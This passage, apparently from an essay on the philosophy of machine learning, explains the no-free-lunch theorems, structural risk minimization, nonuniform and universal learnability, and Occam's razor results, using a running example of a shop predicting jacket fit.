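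In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) argues that the theorems were never meant to recommend weighting all targets equally; equal weights are a tool for comparing algorithms. His central point is that a learner's success outside the sample depends on how well its guesses match the probabilities of the different targets, given the data. Showing that those probabilities are unequal is not enough to justify any particular learner.

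Suppose we start with the 80% weighting, reverse every rule's labels on builds 4 and 5, and give each new rule the old one's weight. The weights are just as unequal as before, but after three fits the probability that build 4 fits is now 20% instead of 80%. A shop that knows only that the weights are unequal cannot tell whether to expect the pattern to continue or break.

Wolpert applies the same reasoning to cross-validation, a common way of choosing among learners by testing them on records held back from training. Anti-cross-validation chooses the learner that does *worst* on those records. When targets are weighted by the size of the win, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation on as many targets as it loses. Wolpert does not expect any scientist to prefer it, but he argues that the preference for cross-validation must correspond to some assumption about the world, which nobody has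 managed to state formally. He also notes that methods with equal average performance can differ in other ways. For example, one search algorithm may sometimes beat another by a margin that the other never matches when it wins. He speculates that such differences might one day justify cross-validation.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that critics conceded too much to Wolpert by replying with evidence that the world is regular. Wolpert had argued in his 1996 paper that users of an algorithm must show that the true weights favour it, and that learners also perform equally when averaged over all possible weightings. But that average gives every weighting equal weight, so the original objection to equal weights applies to it too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert should first justify his own weights, and they doubt that it even makes sense to speak of targets arising in the universe with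 fixed probabilities.

They are right about the claim that all learners are equivalent, which depends on the equal weights. This doesn't help the shop much, because the textbook theorem needs no weights and still rules out a learner that works everywhere. The usual reply, which Sutherland also gives, is that the world is not uniformly random and that we know from experience that some classes work better than others. This is surely true, but the shop did not get that knowledge from its 200 records, so anyone who relies on it is supplying an inductive bias.

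### Failure without weights

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) shows that, for one kind of problem, even a good learner's successes do not outnumber its failures when compared without weights. The learner sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and guesses each next bit. In the strictest version, it succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

Any method succeeds on only countably many sequences. If a method makes no mistakes on a sequence after the first N bits, those N bits determine the whole sequence, because each later bit is whatever the method guesses. There are only countably many finite strings of bits, so there are only countably many such sequences. Since there are uncountably many infinite sequences, the method fails on uncountably many of them.

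A more lenient test lets a method keep making mistakes as long as their share of all guesses shrinks to zero. Every method now succeeds on uncountably many sequences, so counting no longer distinguishes the set of successes from the set of failures. Belot instead uses a topological notion and shows that the set of successes is "meagre". Suppose two players build a sequence by taking turns to add a string of bits, and the second player wins if the finished sequence is outside the set. The set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always wins. For the set of successes, the second player can keep adding bits that the method will guess wrongly, each time at least as many as the sequence already has. After each of these turns, the method has been wrong at least half the time, so its share of mistakes cannot shrink to zero.

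Belot's results also show that no method is best. Every method has an "evil twin", which always guesses the opposite bit and succeeds on entirely different sequences. For every method there is also a strictly better one. The better method follows a chosen sequence on which the original fails, and switches to the original at the first mismatch with the data. It succeeds wherever the original does, and on the chosen sequence too. Methods are therefore not all equivalent. Belot proves results of both sorts for several other versions of the problem, including some in which learners predict probabilities and some in which both the learner and the sequence must be computable.

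These results avoid Rao, Gordon and Spears's objection to weighting, but a related doubt remains. Most infinite sequences have no pattern, and nobody expected to predict them. Patterned sequences are rare among all possible sequences, but they need not be rare among the ones we encounter.

### Learning the bias from past problems

The shop may be able to learn its bias from earlier jackets, if experience shows which classes work. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, which Sutherland co-authored, argues that experience cannot be the ultimate source of a bias, because the counting theorem applies to past problems too.

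Suppose the shop will sell 12 jackets, each with its own rule for the five builds. Suppose also that it knows the complete rules for the first ten, which is far more than real records would reveal. Each jacket has 32 possible rules, so there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible combinations for the last two. Each possible rule for the eleventh jacket appears in 32 of these combinations, even if the first ten jackets all had the same rule. The proof treats each jacket's number as the input and its complete rule as the label. Learning from past jackets is then an ordinary learning problem with 12 inputs and 32 possible labels, in which the shop has seen the labels of ten inputs.

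Suppose a learner faces a sequence of N problems, each a function that assigns one of k labels to each of n inputs. After the first m problems, the sequence can continue in k^((N−m)n) ways, and each of the k^n functions comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them. The result assumes finitely many inputs and labels, and it allows every sequence of problems, however unrelated they are. If later problems are assumed to resemble earlier ones, the count no longer applies, because that assumption rules out most of the sequences.

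To show that experience is worthless, the corollary would need equal weights for all sequences of jackets, and the shop has no more reason to accept these than equal weights for rules. The corollary is a stronger argument against experience as the *only* source of bias, because all 1,024 continuations are consistent with the past, so something else has to favour some of them. Sutherland's remark that experience shows which classes work is compatible with this. It sensibly explains why a shop prefers rectangles, but it assumes that past problems resemble future ones.

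Wolpert makes a similar point about two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms. If Smith's algorithms have usually beaten Jones's, predicting that they will keep winning does worse than the opposite prediction in as many possible worlds as it does better. This is true even if Jones only ever produces random search.

The no-free-lunch theorems also apply to evolution, though it might seem to be an exception because it began with no knowledge. The 2026 paper describes an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed response to each of 19 situations. In each situation, only one of 19 responses is safe. If every possible set of responses is equally common at birth and the creatures face a new situation each day, one in 19 of those still alive survives each day. Selection removes the creatures that responded wrongly to earlier situations, but the survivors are no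 better prepared for the next one. They do better than chance only if the original population was uneven in a helpful way. The paper suggests that real evolution did start with such an advantage, because molecules readily form simple computing machines, and it bases its case for universal induction partly on this.

### Justification relative to a class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer the sceptic by distinguishing two kinds of learning algorithm. The no-free-lunch theorems concern data-only learners, which take a sample and return a rule. Such a learner must have a built-in bias, and one can always ask why anybody should trust it. ERM by itself is not data-only, because it also needs a hypothesis class. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the textbook theorem applies to ERM with any particular class, so the combination has a bias, which comes from the class.

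ERM should be judged by how well it uses the class it is given. ERM with a class H is guaranteed not to do much worse than any other learner that picks its rule from H. The textbook theorem is consistent with this, because a rival that beats ERM with H by a wide margin on the bad distribution must use a different class. Anti-ERM has no similar guarantee, since with enough data it ends up close to the worst rule in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald know of no condition under which anti-ERM is provably better than ERM with the same class, and they argue that cross-validation is superior to anti-cross-validation for the same reason.

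Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that ERM has a bias of its own, because it relies on the evidence so far not being misleading. They trace this bias to the assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution. The usual statement of the learning problem already includes this assumption, and when it holds, relying on the sample is provably sound.

The answer works less well for learners that do not separate the hypothesis class from the algorithm. The nearest-neighbour method, for example, predicts that each new customer will have the same result as the most similar customer in the records, and it is hard to identify the class it chooses from. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this and restrict their defence to the many standard methods that take a class as an input.

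Even for those methods, the justification is conditional on the choice of class. If exactly the taller half of customers need long sleeves, a shop that runs ERM on left-facing thresholds is wrong about at least half of all customers, yet it has the same justification relative to its class as a shop that runs ERM on right-facing ones. A shop can trust ERM if it has good reason to believe that its class contains a useful rule, but that reason has to come from elsewhere.

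Philosophers have looked for that reason in David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that all reasoning from past to future relies on a principle that nature is uniform, which we cannot prove by logic and cannot support by experience without circularity. Elliott Sober replied that every such inference needs some assumption, but that Hume was wrong to conclude that they all need the same one. On this view, the shop needs only a belief about jackets and bodies, which Samir Okasha finds less troubling than an enormous, untestable assumption about the whole world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find the local view closer to how people inquire, but they don't think it defeats the sceptic, who can ask for the reasons behind each local assumption in turn.

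Justifying the choice of a hypothesis class soon raises questions outside machine learning. The shop might prefer rectangles because a tailor told it that jackets fit people within a range of heights and a range of weights. The tailor learned this from fitting many earlier customers, and whether they are a guide to later ones is an instance of Hume's problem of induction.

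## Letting the data choose among several classes

A shop that cannot justify any single class may still be able to name several plausible ones, such as upright rectangles, tilted rectangles and ellipses, and use its records to choose among them. Learning theorists have two main methods for doing this. One tests the candidates on customers held back from training, and the other penalizes each class for its capacity.

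### Testing candidates on held-back customers

Suppose a chain of shops pools 20,000 records. It runs ERM on half of them once for each class on its list, which gives one candidate rule per class. The other 10,000 customers form a validation set. They played no part in producing the candidates, so each candidate counts as a rule fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each one, and the union bound extends it to all N. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every candidate on m validation customers is within

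$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of its true risk. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Candidates | Largest gap between validation error and true risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.030 |
| 10^20 | 0.050 |

As with ERM, when the chain picks the candidate with the lowest validation error, that candidate's true risk can exceed the best candidate's by up to twice the gap. This is at most 4.1 percentage points with 100 candidates and 5.9 with a million.

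It doesn't matter where the candidates come from. A candidate could be a tailor's guess or the output of a program whose hypothesis class has infinite VC dimension. This is why *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* notes that a validation set can, in some ways, make any class effectively small.

Choosing from a list therefore adds little to the gap, but the list still has to come from the chain. If all million candidates are coin-toss rules, even the best of them is useless. The list also can't include every possible rule. With 40 million combinations of height and weight there are 2^(40 million) rules, and the formula gives a gap of about 37, which guarantees nothing because no error can exceed 1.

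Validation also takes 10,000 customers' records out of training. Once the chain has studied the validation errors, those records are no longer fresh data for any candidate it designs afterward. Cross-validation wastes less data by using different parts of the records for validation in turn, but Sterkenburg notes that theorists understand it less well.

### Structural risk minimization

Structural risk minimization (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, uses all the records both to train the rules and to choose among the classes. Before seeing any data, the chain fixes a finite or infinite sequence of classes H₁, H₂, …, each of finite VC dimension, and gives each class Hₙ a weight w(n). The weights must add up to at most 1.

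Let ε_n(m, δ) be the smallest gap between training error and true risk that uniform convergence guarantees for H_n, given m examples and a failure probability of δ. If every class had a failure probability of δ, the failures could add up to far more than δ. SRM therefore allows class n only its share, w(n)δ. By the union bound, the probability that any class fails is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every n and every h in H_n,

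$$|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|\;\le\;\varepsilon_n(m,\,w(n)\delta)$$

The right-hand side is the penalty for class n. By the quantitative version of the fundamental theorem, it equals, up to a constant,

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_n+\ln(1/w(n))+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where d_n is the VC dimension of H_n. A class pays more if it has a higher capacity or a lower weight. SRM returns the rule with the lowest sum of training error and penalty, and a rule that belongs to several classes pays the smallest of their penalties.

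Let h_SRM be the rule that SRM returns, from class k, and let h be any rule in any class H_n. If the bound above holds, then

$$L_D(h_{SRM})\;\le\;L_S(h_{SRM})+\varepsilon_k(m,w(k)\delta)\;\le\;L_S(h)+\varepsilon_n(m,w(n)\delta)\;\le\;L_D(h)+2\,\varepsilon_n(m,w(n)\delta)$$

The middle step holds because SRM minimizes the sum of training error and penalty. If the best rule in the whole collection first appears in class n*, the true risk of h_SRM exceeds that rule's true risk by at most twice the penalty of class n*. Statisticians call this an oracle bound because knowing n* would require an oracle.

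### A hundred nested classes

Suppose the chain predicts from height alone, using rules of the form "the jacket fits wherever this polynomial in height is positive". Let H_n contain the rules whose polynomial has degree at most n − 1. Then H₁ contains only "always yes" and "always no", each class contains the one before it, and H_n has VC dimension n. The chain stops at H₁₀₀ and gives each class a weight of 1/100. It has 10,000 training customers, and δ = 0.05. Sterkenburg plots the bounds for a sequence of this kind. Leaving out the constant, the error terms are:

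| Method | Where the best rule first appears | Error term |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on H₁₀₀ | any class | √((100 + ln 20)/10,000) = 0.101 |
| SRM | H₂₅ | √((25 + ln 100 + ln 20)/10,000) = 0.057 |
| SRM | H₁₀₀ | √((100 + ln 100 + ln 20)/10,000) = 0.104 |

The weights add ln 100, or about 4.6, to every class, as if each class's VC dimension were between four and five higher. SRM therefore has a smaller error term than ERM if the best rule first appears in one of the first 95 classes, and a slightly larger one if it first appears in the last five. If the chain knew in advance to use H₂₅, it could run ERM on that class alone, with an error term of 0.053. Not knowing which of the hundred classes to use adds only 0.004 to this.

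The chain of classes can be infinite instead of stopping at 100. The weights 6/(π²n²) sum to 1 over all n and give a term of 0.059 for H₂₅. Only finitely many classes can win, because either "always yes" or "always no" is wrong on at most half the sample. With a constant of 1 and 10,000 customers, no class beyond about the 2,700th can make up for its penalty.

ERM can be run without a value for the constant, but SRM requires one to compute the penalty it adds to the training error. Suppose the lowest training errors in five of the classes are as follows. The last three columns show the training error plus the penalty, in per cent, for three values of the constant.

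| Class | Lowest training error | Constant 0.3 | Constant 1 | Constant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 40 | 40.9 | 42.9 | 48.8 |
| H₁₀ | 18 | 19.3 | 22.2 | **30.6** |
| H₂₅ | 15 | 16.7 | **20.7** | 32.1 |
| H₅₀ | 14 | 16.3 | 21.6 | 36.8 |
| H₁₀₀ | 12 | **15.1** | 22.4 | 43.1 |

Of these five classes, SRM chooses H₁₀₀ if the constant is 0.3, H₂₅ if it is 1 and H₁₀ if it is 3. The constants that theorists can prove are large, so SRM with a proved constant will tend to choose small classes. Validation involves no unknown constant, and Sterkenburg suggests that it may work better in practice when data are plentiful.

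### The luckiness defence

Sterkenburg argues that the chain should use SRM even if it has no reason to think that a low-degree polynomial predicts fit well. The argument rests on a principle called luckiness, from Grünwald's work on a related method. If an early class contains a good rule, the chain is lucky and its error term falls from 0.101 to 0.057 or less. Otherwise, the term rises only to 0.104.

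Sterkenburg objects that a chain that turned to SRM because a guarantee of 0.101 was too weak is not helped by one of 0.104. The reply relies on the other guarantee, that training error is close to true risk. The chain does not know n*, but it can see which class SRM chose and how large that class's penalty is. If SRM returns a rule from an early class with a low training error, the rule is probably good. A high training error in an early class is a reliable sign that the class is bad. If SRM chooses a late class despite the heavy penalty, the chain's ordering probably fits the data poorly. In the last two cases the chain should think again.

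This is a good reason to prefer SRM to ERM on the same collection of rules, but it does not make a lucky ordering more likely. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension 25 can produce fewer than one in three million of the possible labellings of 100 customers. This holds however the chain constructs its 25th class, so any ordering is lucky for only a tiny share of the possible patterns. If the chain's ordering is unlucky, the guarantee does not help it choose another, and it has to test the next one on new customers.

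### The order and the weights

Suppose a rival chain takes the same hundred classes and reverses every rule's answers for customers taller than 180 cm. The new classes are nested and have the same VC dimensions, so the SRM penalties and guarantee are the same. But the rival's first class contains the rule "the jacket fits everyone up to 180 cm and nobody taller" instead of "always yes". With the same records, the two chains may well end up with different rules.

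The classes don't have to be ordered by polynomial degree. Someone could put one particular rule of degree 99 in a class of its own at the front of the sequence, where its error term would be only 0.028. This is legitimate as long as they do it before seeing the records. Sterkenburg concludes that the theory cannot justify one way of dividing up the rules over another. It therefore supports no general advice such as "if a straight line and a quadratic curve fit equally well, choose the line", which SRM follows only if somebody has put the lines first.

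The weights have less influence because they enter through a logarithm. Cutting the weight of H₂₅ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises its term only from 0.057 to 0.065. The weights matter most when every class contains a single rule, because all the capacities are then equal and the terms differ only through the weights. A common choice is to give more weight to rules with shorter descriptions.

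*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* describes the result as a trade-off. A small class protects the learner from overfitting, meaning a true risk much higher than the training error, but it may fit the data badly. SRM on a rich enough collection can fit any data, but it is protected from overfitting only if its order of preference suits the problem.

### Simple and complex worlds

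Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, tried to calculate the harm done by an unsuitable preference for simple or complex models. They compared two families of models that predict a number, a simple one with VC dimension h_S and a complex one with a larger VC dimension, h_C. Neither contains the other. In a "simple world", a model from the simple family generates the data, with a little noise added, and in a "complex world" a model from the complex family does. The lowest true risk in the right family is Δ lower than the lowest in the wrong family.

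A method succeeds if it picks a model from the right family. ERM picks whichever model has the lower training error, and SRM first adds a penalty, φ_S or φ_C. If errors range from 0 to 1, the penalty for a family of VC dimension h is

$$\varphi=\sqrt{\frac{h\ln(2em/h)+\ln(8/\delta)}{m}}$$

ERM is safe once φ_S + φ_C is below Δ, because the sample may make the wrong family look better than it is by one of these amounts and the right family look worse by the other. SRM also gives the simple family a head start of φ_C − φ_S. In a simple world, the head start helps the right family, so the requirement drops to 2φ_S < Δ. In a complex world it helps the wrong family, and the requirement becomes 2φ_C < Δ. For VC dimensions of 5 and 50, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, these conditions give the following sample sizes:

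| Method | World | Sufficient sample size |
|---|---|---|
| SRM | simple | about 22,000 |
| ERM | either | about 86,000 |
| SRM | complex | about 202,000 |

The paper's abstract concludes that a preference for simple models "provably slows down" learning in some situations. As Sterkenburg objects, its theorems do not quite prove this, because they compare only upper bounds on the number of examples each method needs. Either method might succeed with far fewer, so the comparison does not show which one needs more. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues themselves say that the sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and that SRM might need fewer examples than ERM on some distributions even in a complex world, though they expect such cases to be exceptions.

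SRM is likely to do harm when the complex family is the better one. In this example, with 10,000 examples, the penalty for the complex family is 11.7 percentage points larger than for the simple one, which outweighs the complex family's real advantage of 10 points. SRM would therefore choose the wrong family even if every training error equalled the true risk, while ERM would choose the right one. Similar cases may be common, since bounds of this kind are usually far too pessimistic.

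The hundred polynomial classes are nested, so the analysis doesn't cover them. The largest class always contains a rule at least as good as any in the others, so there is no separate "right" family to find. The paper also assumes that the learner knows Δ, or at least a lower bound on it, although the order of the three sample sizes is the same for every Δ. The authors had not yet tested the results in experiments.

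### Sample sizes that depend on the rule

The rules based on polynomials of every degree together have infinite VC dimension, so they are not PAC learnable. SRM nevertheless has a guarantee for them, of a weaker kind called nonuniform learnability. A class H is nonuniformly learnable if there are a learner A and a function m_N such that for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every h in H, every distribution D and every m ≥ m_N(ε, δ, h),

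$$P_{S\sim D^m}\big[\,L_D(A(S))\le L_D(h)+\varepsilon\,\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

Nonuniform learnability differs from PAC learnability only in that the sample size may depend on h, the rule the learner must compete with. Matching a polynomial of degree 2 takes data on fewer customers than matching one of degree 50. If the sample size may also depend on the distribution, the property is called universal consistency.

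| Property | What the sample size may depend on | Which classes have it |
|---|---|---|
| PAC learnability | ε, δ | Those of finite VC dimension |
| Nonuniform learnability | ε, δ, h | Countable unions of classes of finite VC dimension |
| Universal consistency | ε, δ, h, D | Many more, including all rules on a countable set of inputs |

With PAC learnability, the chain can work out how many customers it needs before it collects any records. With nonuniform learnability, it can do so for any particular polynomial, but it doesn't know which polynomial is best, so it can't know when to stop collecting. It still gets a bound on the true risk of the rule it ends up with. Universal consistency provides neither a sample size in advance nor a bound on the true risk.

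Sterkenburg proves that ERM cannot nonuniformly learn any class of infinite VC dimension. Let h be any rule in such a class, and consider a sample of 200 customers. The class shatters some set of 400 inputs. Suppose these are equally common, and each customer's label agrees with h with probability two-thirds. On average, about 121 inputs occur exactly once in the sample, and about 40 of those have a label that contradicts h. ERM can fit all of these labels, including the 40 that contradict h, so on average it disagrees with h on at least a tenth of the inputs. Each disagreement raises the probability of error on that input from one-third to two-thirds, so ERM's true risk is on average at least 3.4 percentage points above that of h. The class also shatters larger sets, so the same problem arises with larger samples, and no sample size that depends only on h is enough. SRM avoids this by penalizing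 rules from classes that can fit so many labels.

### Why no sequence covers every rule

If there are infinitely many inputs, no sequence of classes with finite VC dimension includes every possible rule, so structural risk minimization (SRM) is not guaranteed to eventually match every rule.

Suppose there are infinitely many inputs, and H₁, H₂, … are classes with finite VC dimensions d₁, d₂, …. Then some yes/no rule is in none of these classes. To prove this, choose non-overlapping sets of inputs K₁, K₂, …, where K_n has d_n + 1 members. H_n cannot shatter K_n, because K_n has too many members, so there is a labelling of K_n that no rule in H_n produces. Now take a rule that gives every K_n its missing labelling and labels all other inputs no. For every n, this rule differs from every rule in H_n somewhere on K_n, so it is not in H_n.

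For the polynomial classes, K_n can be any n + 1 heights, with labels that alternate between yes and no. A polynomial of degree n − 1 changes sign at most n − 1 times, and the alternating labels require n changes. We could add the missing rule to the sequence as its own class, but the same construction would then produce another missing rule.

It follows that no learner can nonuniformly learn the class of all rules on infinitely many inputs. Suppose one could, and let group n contain the rules that it can match with n examples at ε = δ = 0.1. On any distribution that a rule in group n labels perfectly, n examples then give the learner a true risk of at most 0.1 with probability at least 90%. By the no-free-lunch theorem, this is impossible if the group has infinite VC dimension. Every group would therefore have finite VC dimension, and together the groups would cover every rule, but no sequence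 of classes with finite VC dimension can do that.

### Consistency and slow learning

Universal consistency is possible even for the class of all rules. If height and weight are recorded in whole millimetres and grams, a learner can memorize the data. For each combination, it predicts the majority label among the customers it has seen, or "no" if it has seen none. Under any fixed distribution, the total probability of the combinations it has not seen approaches zero, and the majority label for each combination settles on the more likely one, so the learner's true risk approaches the Bayes risk.

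This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, whose bad distribution depends on the sample size. For consistency, the distribution stays fixed while the sample grows.

With exact measurements the memorizing learner fails, but the nearest-neighbour method is consistent if it takes a vote among the k most similar customers, where k grows without limit while its share of the sample shrinks to zero. Sterkenburg notes that SRM is also consistent if its classes can approximate every rule. The alternating rule is not in any of the polynomial classes, but on a given distribution a polynomial of high enough degree comes as close to it as one likes. The degree needed depends on the distribution.

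Consistency is a weak property because it concerns only the limit. A learner could answer at random until it had seen a million customers and still be consistent. There is also no rate of convergence that a learner is guaranteed to achieve on every distribution. Sterkenburg cites a 1996 book by Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi for the theorem that shows this. For any learner and any sequence of numbers that starts at 1/16 or less and shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution with a Bayes risk of zero on which the learner's average true risk after m examples is at least the m-th number, for every m.

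The proof spreads customers over rarer and rarer builds. Suppose half of all customers have one of a few common builds, a quarter have one of a million rarer builds, an eighth have one of a trillion, and so on. A single coin toss fixes each build's label permanently, so the Bayes risk is zero. After 10,000 customers, a learner has seen hardly any of the rarer builds, which account for half of all customers. It mislabels about half of those customers, so its true risk is about 25%. Tens of millions of customers bring the risk down to about 12.5%, and halving it again takes tens of trillions. The later groups can be as large as one likes, so each further halving can require as many customers as one likes.

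A chain that relies on consistency therefore cannot tell whether a disappointing result comes from a bad method or from too few customers.

### Learning curves for one distribution at a time

Slow learning is unavoidable for the class of all rules, but smaller classes may allow faster progress. A learning curve shows how the average true risk falls as the sample grows, and each distribution has its own curve. Bousquet and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that a PAC guarantee bounds only the upper envelope of these curves, which is the highest value any of them takes at each sample size. The envelope can have a different shape from every individual curve.

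For example, suppose customers need long sleeves if they are at least t millimetres tall, where heights are whole numbers with no upper limit. A learner predicts long sleeves for everyone at least as tall as the shortest customer it has seen who needed them. Let p be the probability of the shortest height that occurs among customers who need long sleeves. Once a customer of that height has come in, the learner makes no more mistakes. The chance that none of the first m customers has that height is (1 − p)^m, so the error shrinks exponentially on every distribution.

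But p can be very small. If only one height needs long sleeves, the average error is p(1 − p)^m. This is largest when p = 1/(m + 1), where it is about 1/(em), or 0.18% for 200 customers. The envelope therefore falls only at the rate 1/m, although every curve below it eventually falls much faster.

If heights are measured exactly, there may be no shortest height that needs long sleeves. If customers are spread evenly over the ranks from 0 to 1 and the taller half need long sleeves, the shortest customer who needs them in a sample of m has a rank about 1/m above 0.5 on average. In this case the learning curve itself falls like 1/m.

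Bousquet and colleagues proved that, with two labels and realizable distributions, the best learning rate for any nontrivial class is exponential, linear (1/m) or arbitrarily slow. A class can be learned at rate R if some learner's average true risk after m examples is at most C·R(cm) on every realizable distribution, where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution.

The exponential classes are those in which an opponent who chooses the customers one at a time cannot force mistakes forever. With whole-number heights, the opponent can force any finite number of mistakes but must eventually stop, because once a customer has needed long sleeves, only finitely many thresholds are left. With exact heights, the opponent can force mistakes forever.

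A class with a larger VC dimension can have a faster universal rate. Suppose there is a town with k residents for every whole number k, and each rule in the class says that the jacket fits some residents of one town and nobody else. This class shatters the population of every town, so its VC dimension is infinite and it is not PAC learnable. But the jacket fits only finitely many people, so a learner that predicts a fit only for people it has already seen the jacket fit stops making mistakes once it has seen them all. Its error therefore shrinks exponentially on every distribution. The class of thresholds on exact heights has a VC dimension of only 1, but its best universal rate is linear.

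Later work has extended the theorem. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found four possible rates for ERM on realizable distributions, the theorem's three and ln(m)/m. They also proved that no learner can beat the exponential rate. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, dropped the assumption that some rule in the class is perfect, and found four possible optimal rates for the estimation error.

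In that agnostic setting, ERM has only three possible rates, according to *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025). Its estimation error shrinks exponentially for finite classes, faster than 1/√m for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slowly for the rest. The same paper describes a class where ERM is guaranteed only the faster-than-1/√m rate, while another learner that also returns a rule from the class comes close to an exponential rate. The small number of possible rates is specific to problems where the learner predicts a label. If it predicts a number and the error is the absolute difference, infinitely many rates are possible even when the class contains a perfect rule, as *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) reports from earlier work.

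Like the PAC guarantee, the agnostic rates describe only how close the learned rule's error is to that of the best rule in the class. ERM's error approaches that of the best of the thousand left-facing thresholds exponentially fast, even when that threshold misclassifies half of all customers.

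## Whether simplicity can decide the choice

Machine learning textbooks often advise choosing the simplest hypothesis class, a principle known as Occam's razor. Whether learning theory supports this advice depends on what "simple" means.

### Simple classes and simple rules

A class of rules is simple in one sense if it has low capacity, meaning that it can fit few patterns of labels. A single rule is simple in another sense if it has a short description in some language, such as English or a programming language.

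If every rule in a class is simple, the class is simple too, but a simple class may consist entirely of very complicated rules. Suppose descriptions are strings of bits. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) strings of k bits or fewer, so fewer than 2^(k+1) rules have descriptions that short, and the class of all such rules has a VC dimension of at most k. The shop's 1,000 coin-toss rules also form a simple class, with a VC dimension of at most 9, yet each rule records a separate toss for every combination of height and weight. With 40 million combinations, such a rule almost certainly has no description much shorter than 40 million bits.

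Statisticians often count adjustable parameters instead, but this count can be low when capacity is high. The sine rules have a single parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension. The proof encodes the labels of 200 customers in the digits of θ/π, so one parameter stores all 200 labels. The family looks simple only if we ignore how many digits θ has.

Sterkenburg reports that Vapnik took such cases as a reason to discard Occam's razor, while Pedro Domingos took them as evidence that VC dimension doesn't measure simplicity. Sterkenburg thinks "simplicity" can reasonably mean low capacity, because a class that can fit every pattern is complex in an obvious way. The choice of word matters less than the fact that description length depends on how someone describes the rules, while capacity does not.

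Take the functions on the numbers 0 to 18, where f₁(x) = x seemed simpler than the cubic f₂. Suppose somebody records, instead of each label y, the quantity

$$z = y-(x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

Anyone can convert y into z and back, so the records contain the same information. But f₂ is now the rule z = x, and f₁ is the cubic. H₂ consists of the functions of the form a₁x + a₀, which made up H₁ before. Each class still has 361 members. Someone who prefers short formulas would pick f₁ when the records use y and f₂ when they use z.

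### The Occam's razor theorem

In 1987, Blumer and colleagues published a theorem under the title "Occam's Razor". According to Sterkenburg, they concluded that the razor "produces hypotheses that with high probability will be predictive of future observations".

The theorem concerns learners that compress their data. Suppose the shop fixes a language in advance, and its learner looks for a rule of at most 20 bits that makes no mistakes on the sample. There are fewer than 2^21 rules of that length, or about two million. By the formula for a finite class with a perfect rule, 176 customers are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If the learner finds a 20-bit rule that labels all 176 correctly, the shop can be confident, in the same sense as for the other guarantees, that the rule's true risk is at most 10%.

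The permitted length may also grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly. If the limit is 10√m bits, about 4,900 customers are enough, and the learner may use rules of up to 700 bits. A rule that lists the outcomes needs at least one bit per customer, and there are too many rules of that length for a useful guarantee at any sample size. Blumer and colleagues worked in Valiant's framework, so they also required the learner to run in a feasible number of steps. In 1990 Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a converse for many classes: if a feasible algorithm can learn the class, a feasible algorithm can compress samples from it.

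The theorem is correct, but it is open to an objection that Pearl raised against his own results in 1978, that short descriptions matter only because there are few of them. In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann used this point to prove a rival theorem. His "Anti-Occam algorithm", as Sterkenburg describes it, chooses from small sets of rules with *long* descriptions and has a parallel guarantee.

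The shop could build such a learner by writing down two million coin-toss rules before it opens. If one of them labels 176 customers correctly, the shop has the same reason to trust it as to trust a 20-bit rule. But if the customers all have different builds, the chance that any of the two million rules labels them all correctly is less than one in 10^46. A 20-bit rule might well succeed, because jackets tend to fit people within certain ranges of height and weight, though the theorem neither uses nor implies this fact.

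Domingos objected in 1999 to the claim that, of two rules with the same training error, the simpler one probably has the lower true risk. He treated whether simplicity is desirable for its own sake as a separate question. He argued from the no-free-lunch theorems that for every domain where the simpler rule is more accurate, there is another where the more complex one is. He also explained that, by results like Blumer's, if we choose a small set of rules before seeing the data and "by good fortune" one of them fits, we can expect it to keep fitting. The theory doesn't help us choose a set that will contain such a rule.

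Choosing a language and a limit on description length is a practical way to commit to a small set of rules without listing them. This may partly explain why a preference for simple rules so often goes with low capacity, but it doesn't show that the rules in the set are good.

### Weights based on description length

A less strict alternative to a length limit is to admit rules of any length but give longer ones less weight. *Understanding Machine Learning* describes a version of structural risk minimization (SRM) in which each class contains a single rule with weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the rule's description in bits.

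SRM needs weights that add up to at most 1. They do if no description is the beginning of another. To see why, toss a fair coin repeatedly and write down the results as bits. The sequence starts with a given description of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), and it can start with at most one of the descriptions, so these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each rule, with its own share of δ, gives the following bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h satisfies

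$$|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ell(h)\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 10,000 customers and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 3.5 percentage points for a 30-bit rule and 18.7 points for a 1,000-bit rule.

The textbook presents this as a formal justification of Occam's razor, then immediately qualifies it. The same rule may take 30 bits in one language and 1,000 in another. The rule's true risk and training error are the same in both, so the difference between 3.5 and 18.7 points comes entirely from the shop's choice of language. Sterkenburg quotes the textbook's statement that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The bound holds for any language the shop chooses before seeing the sample.

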